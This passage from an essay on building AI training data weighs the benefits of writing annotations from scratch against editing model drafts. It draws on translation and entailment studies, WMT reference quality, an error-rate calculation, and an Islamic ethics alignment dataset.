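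The study involved 16 professional translators for French to English and 16 for English to German. French to English took them 54.6 seconds per sentence with the interactive tool and 46.0 with editing, while English to German took 63.3 and 51.8. They were already used to editing, and many thought they would get faster with the tool through practice. They changed slightly more of the machine's output with the tool, and independent raters preferred the resulting translations for French to English but not for English to German.

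Green and colleagues then retrained the system on the corrections and measured how many edits per hundred words its new output needed. For English to German, the rate fell from 44.05 to 42.35 with the interactive data and from 41.05 to 40.34 with the edited data. Most of the improvement with the interactive data came from features based on logs of how people had worked, although the abstract presents it as an advantage of interactive translation. Without those features, the interactive data lowered the rate by only 0.06, to 43.99, compared with 0.71 for the edited data.

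For French to English, the interactive corrections lowered the rate by 1.32 without logs, but the paper omits the matching result for edited data. The study also tested each system against corrections from its own condition. So it suggests that records of the writing process are worth keeping, but not that the less anchored text was better training data.

The other comparison supports writing from scratch more clearly. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) gave professional annotators a sentence, called the premise, and had them produce sentences that were true, false or undecided given that premise. In the baseline method, annotators wrote into empty boxes. The two editing methods filled the boxes in advance, one with the premise and the other with a similar sentence from Wikipedia. One annotator, starting from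 a premise about a standpoint that promotes Deaf people's rights, produced a false sentence by changing "promote" to "demote" and cutting the end.

The researchers collected 8,500 examples with each method, trained models on them and tested how much this training helped with eight other language tasks. The baseline, in which annotators wrote into empty boxes, reliably gave the best results, even though some annotators began the later methods with more feedback and practice. Editing didn't save time either, as annotators took three to four minutes per premise with every method.

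Annotators who write false sentences from scratch often use words like "not", so a model can guess the label without reading the premise. Having annotators edit a copy of the premise instead largely removed this pattern. The edited data looked cleaner on a standard check but trained less useful models, which is a good reason to test a dataset by training on it.

The starting sentences in this study were human-written, not a model's attempt at the task, and the annotators had to change their meaning. An annotator who revises a good draft tries to preserve most of it, so the result may not apply to revising model drafts.

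A modern version would randomly assign prompts to be answered from scratch or by editing a model draft, train a copy of the same model on each set, and have judges compare the two models' answers without knowing which was which. It would need to compare the methods at equal cost as well as at equal numbers of examples. At the 15 minutes per answer and 6 per edit assumed in the budget above, the same wages pay for two and a half times as many edited answers, and the larger dataset might make up for the greater anchoring.

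### When the annotator would have written something worse

An independent answer is a better example only if the annotator is good enough, and in translation that can no longer be assumed. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examines the WMT competition, where experts mark errors in human references as well as in machine translations. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs examined. In 2024, no human reference ranked first in any of the three pairs. The references came sixth and ninth among 19 entries for English to German, eighth of 15 for English to Spanish, and second of 15 for Japanese to Chinese.

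Between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. The range is wide partly because the raters and guidelines differed from year to year.

The references lost to the best of about 15 systems, but most references still beat the majority of the systems, so the results don't mean that any model's draft now beats any translator. A team needs to compare its own drafting model with its own annotators. Translation models have improved since 2024, so a team that assumes its annotators write better than the model should check.

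A simple calculation shows when editing leaves fewer errors than writing from scratch. Suppose a fraction d of the claims in the drafts are wrong, editors fix a fraction c of those, and they spoil a fraction f of the claims that were right:

errors after editing = d × (1 − c) + (1 − d) × f

Suppose editors fix half of the wrong claims and spoil 1% of the right ones, and that 8% of claims are wrong when the same people write unaided. If 10% of the drafts' claims are wrong, 5.9% are wrong after editing, so editing is better. If 20% are wrong, 10.8% are wrong after editing, so writing unaided is better. The two methods are equal when about 14% of the drafts' claims are wrong.

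Anchoring lowers c, because editors accept errors they would not have made themselves. This does the most harm when drafts are poor. When drafts are good, helping editors catch more errors reduces errors more than having them write from scratch. In the first case above, raising c from 50% to 70% would reduce the remaining errors from 5.9% to 3.9%, whereas writing from scratch would increase them to 8%.

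The calculation covers only claims that are right or wrong, and leaves out the loss of variety across annotators.

### Better writing from a worse source

A model that writes better than an annotator is not necessarily a better source for what the answer should contain. If a project is studying how people in a particular town would phrase a refusal to a neighbour, or what they think is fair when dividing an inheritance, it needs the annotator's own answer. A fluent draft can replace that with a generic answer the annotator finds acceptable. In Röttger and colleagues' study, writers often preferred the model's version of their own political opinions, although readers found those versions more extreme.

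The famine answer requires both kinds of contribution. The year is a matter of fact, and a model with good sources will probably get it right more often than a tired annotator. Whether the government could have prevented the deaths is a judgement, and a project might want several people's own views on it.

For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), seven specialists in Islamic ethics, theology and law produced roughly 2,800 example answers in Arabic and English over about a year. The dataset includes only prompts for which at least one of three models had given an unacceptable answer. For each prompt, the specialists could write an answer from scratch, edit a model's answer or adapt material from scholarly sources. They usually replaced a draft rather than editing it if it had basic factual or ethical faults, missed an essential distinction or relied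 on unsuitable reasoning.

A light edit would often have failed to meet the guidelines. The researchers did not want answers that added Islamic references to reasoning developed independently of the tradition. If a question assumed a particular idea of rights or autonomy, the answer could point this out and approach the issue differently. An editor could quickly insert a quotation from the Qur'an into a draft, but this would leave its framing unchanged.

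Fine-tuning on these answers worked well by the experts' own standard. In blind comparisons on 150 new prompts, assessors preferred the fine-tuned model in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. Adding about 5,400 preference pairs gave no significant further gain (28.0% against 20.9%, p = .166). The researchers built some of those pairs by matching the same expert answers with unacceptable model answers, so these pairs may have added little new information.

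The project can't show whether the from-scratch answers were more useful than the edited ones. The experts chose whether to edit or start over after seeing the drafts, and they tended to start over when the drafts were worst. The from-scratch answers therefore probably belong to the prompts that are hardest for models, which would bias any comparison. Randomly assigning the method for a few hundred prompts would have avoided this bias, but the experts would have had to edit some drafts they would rather have thrown away.
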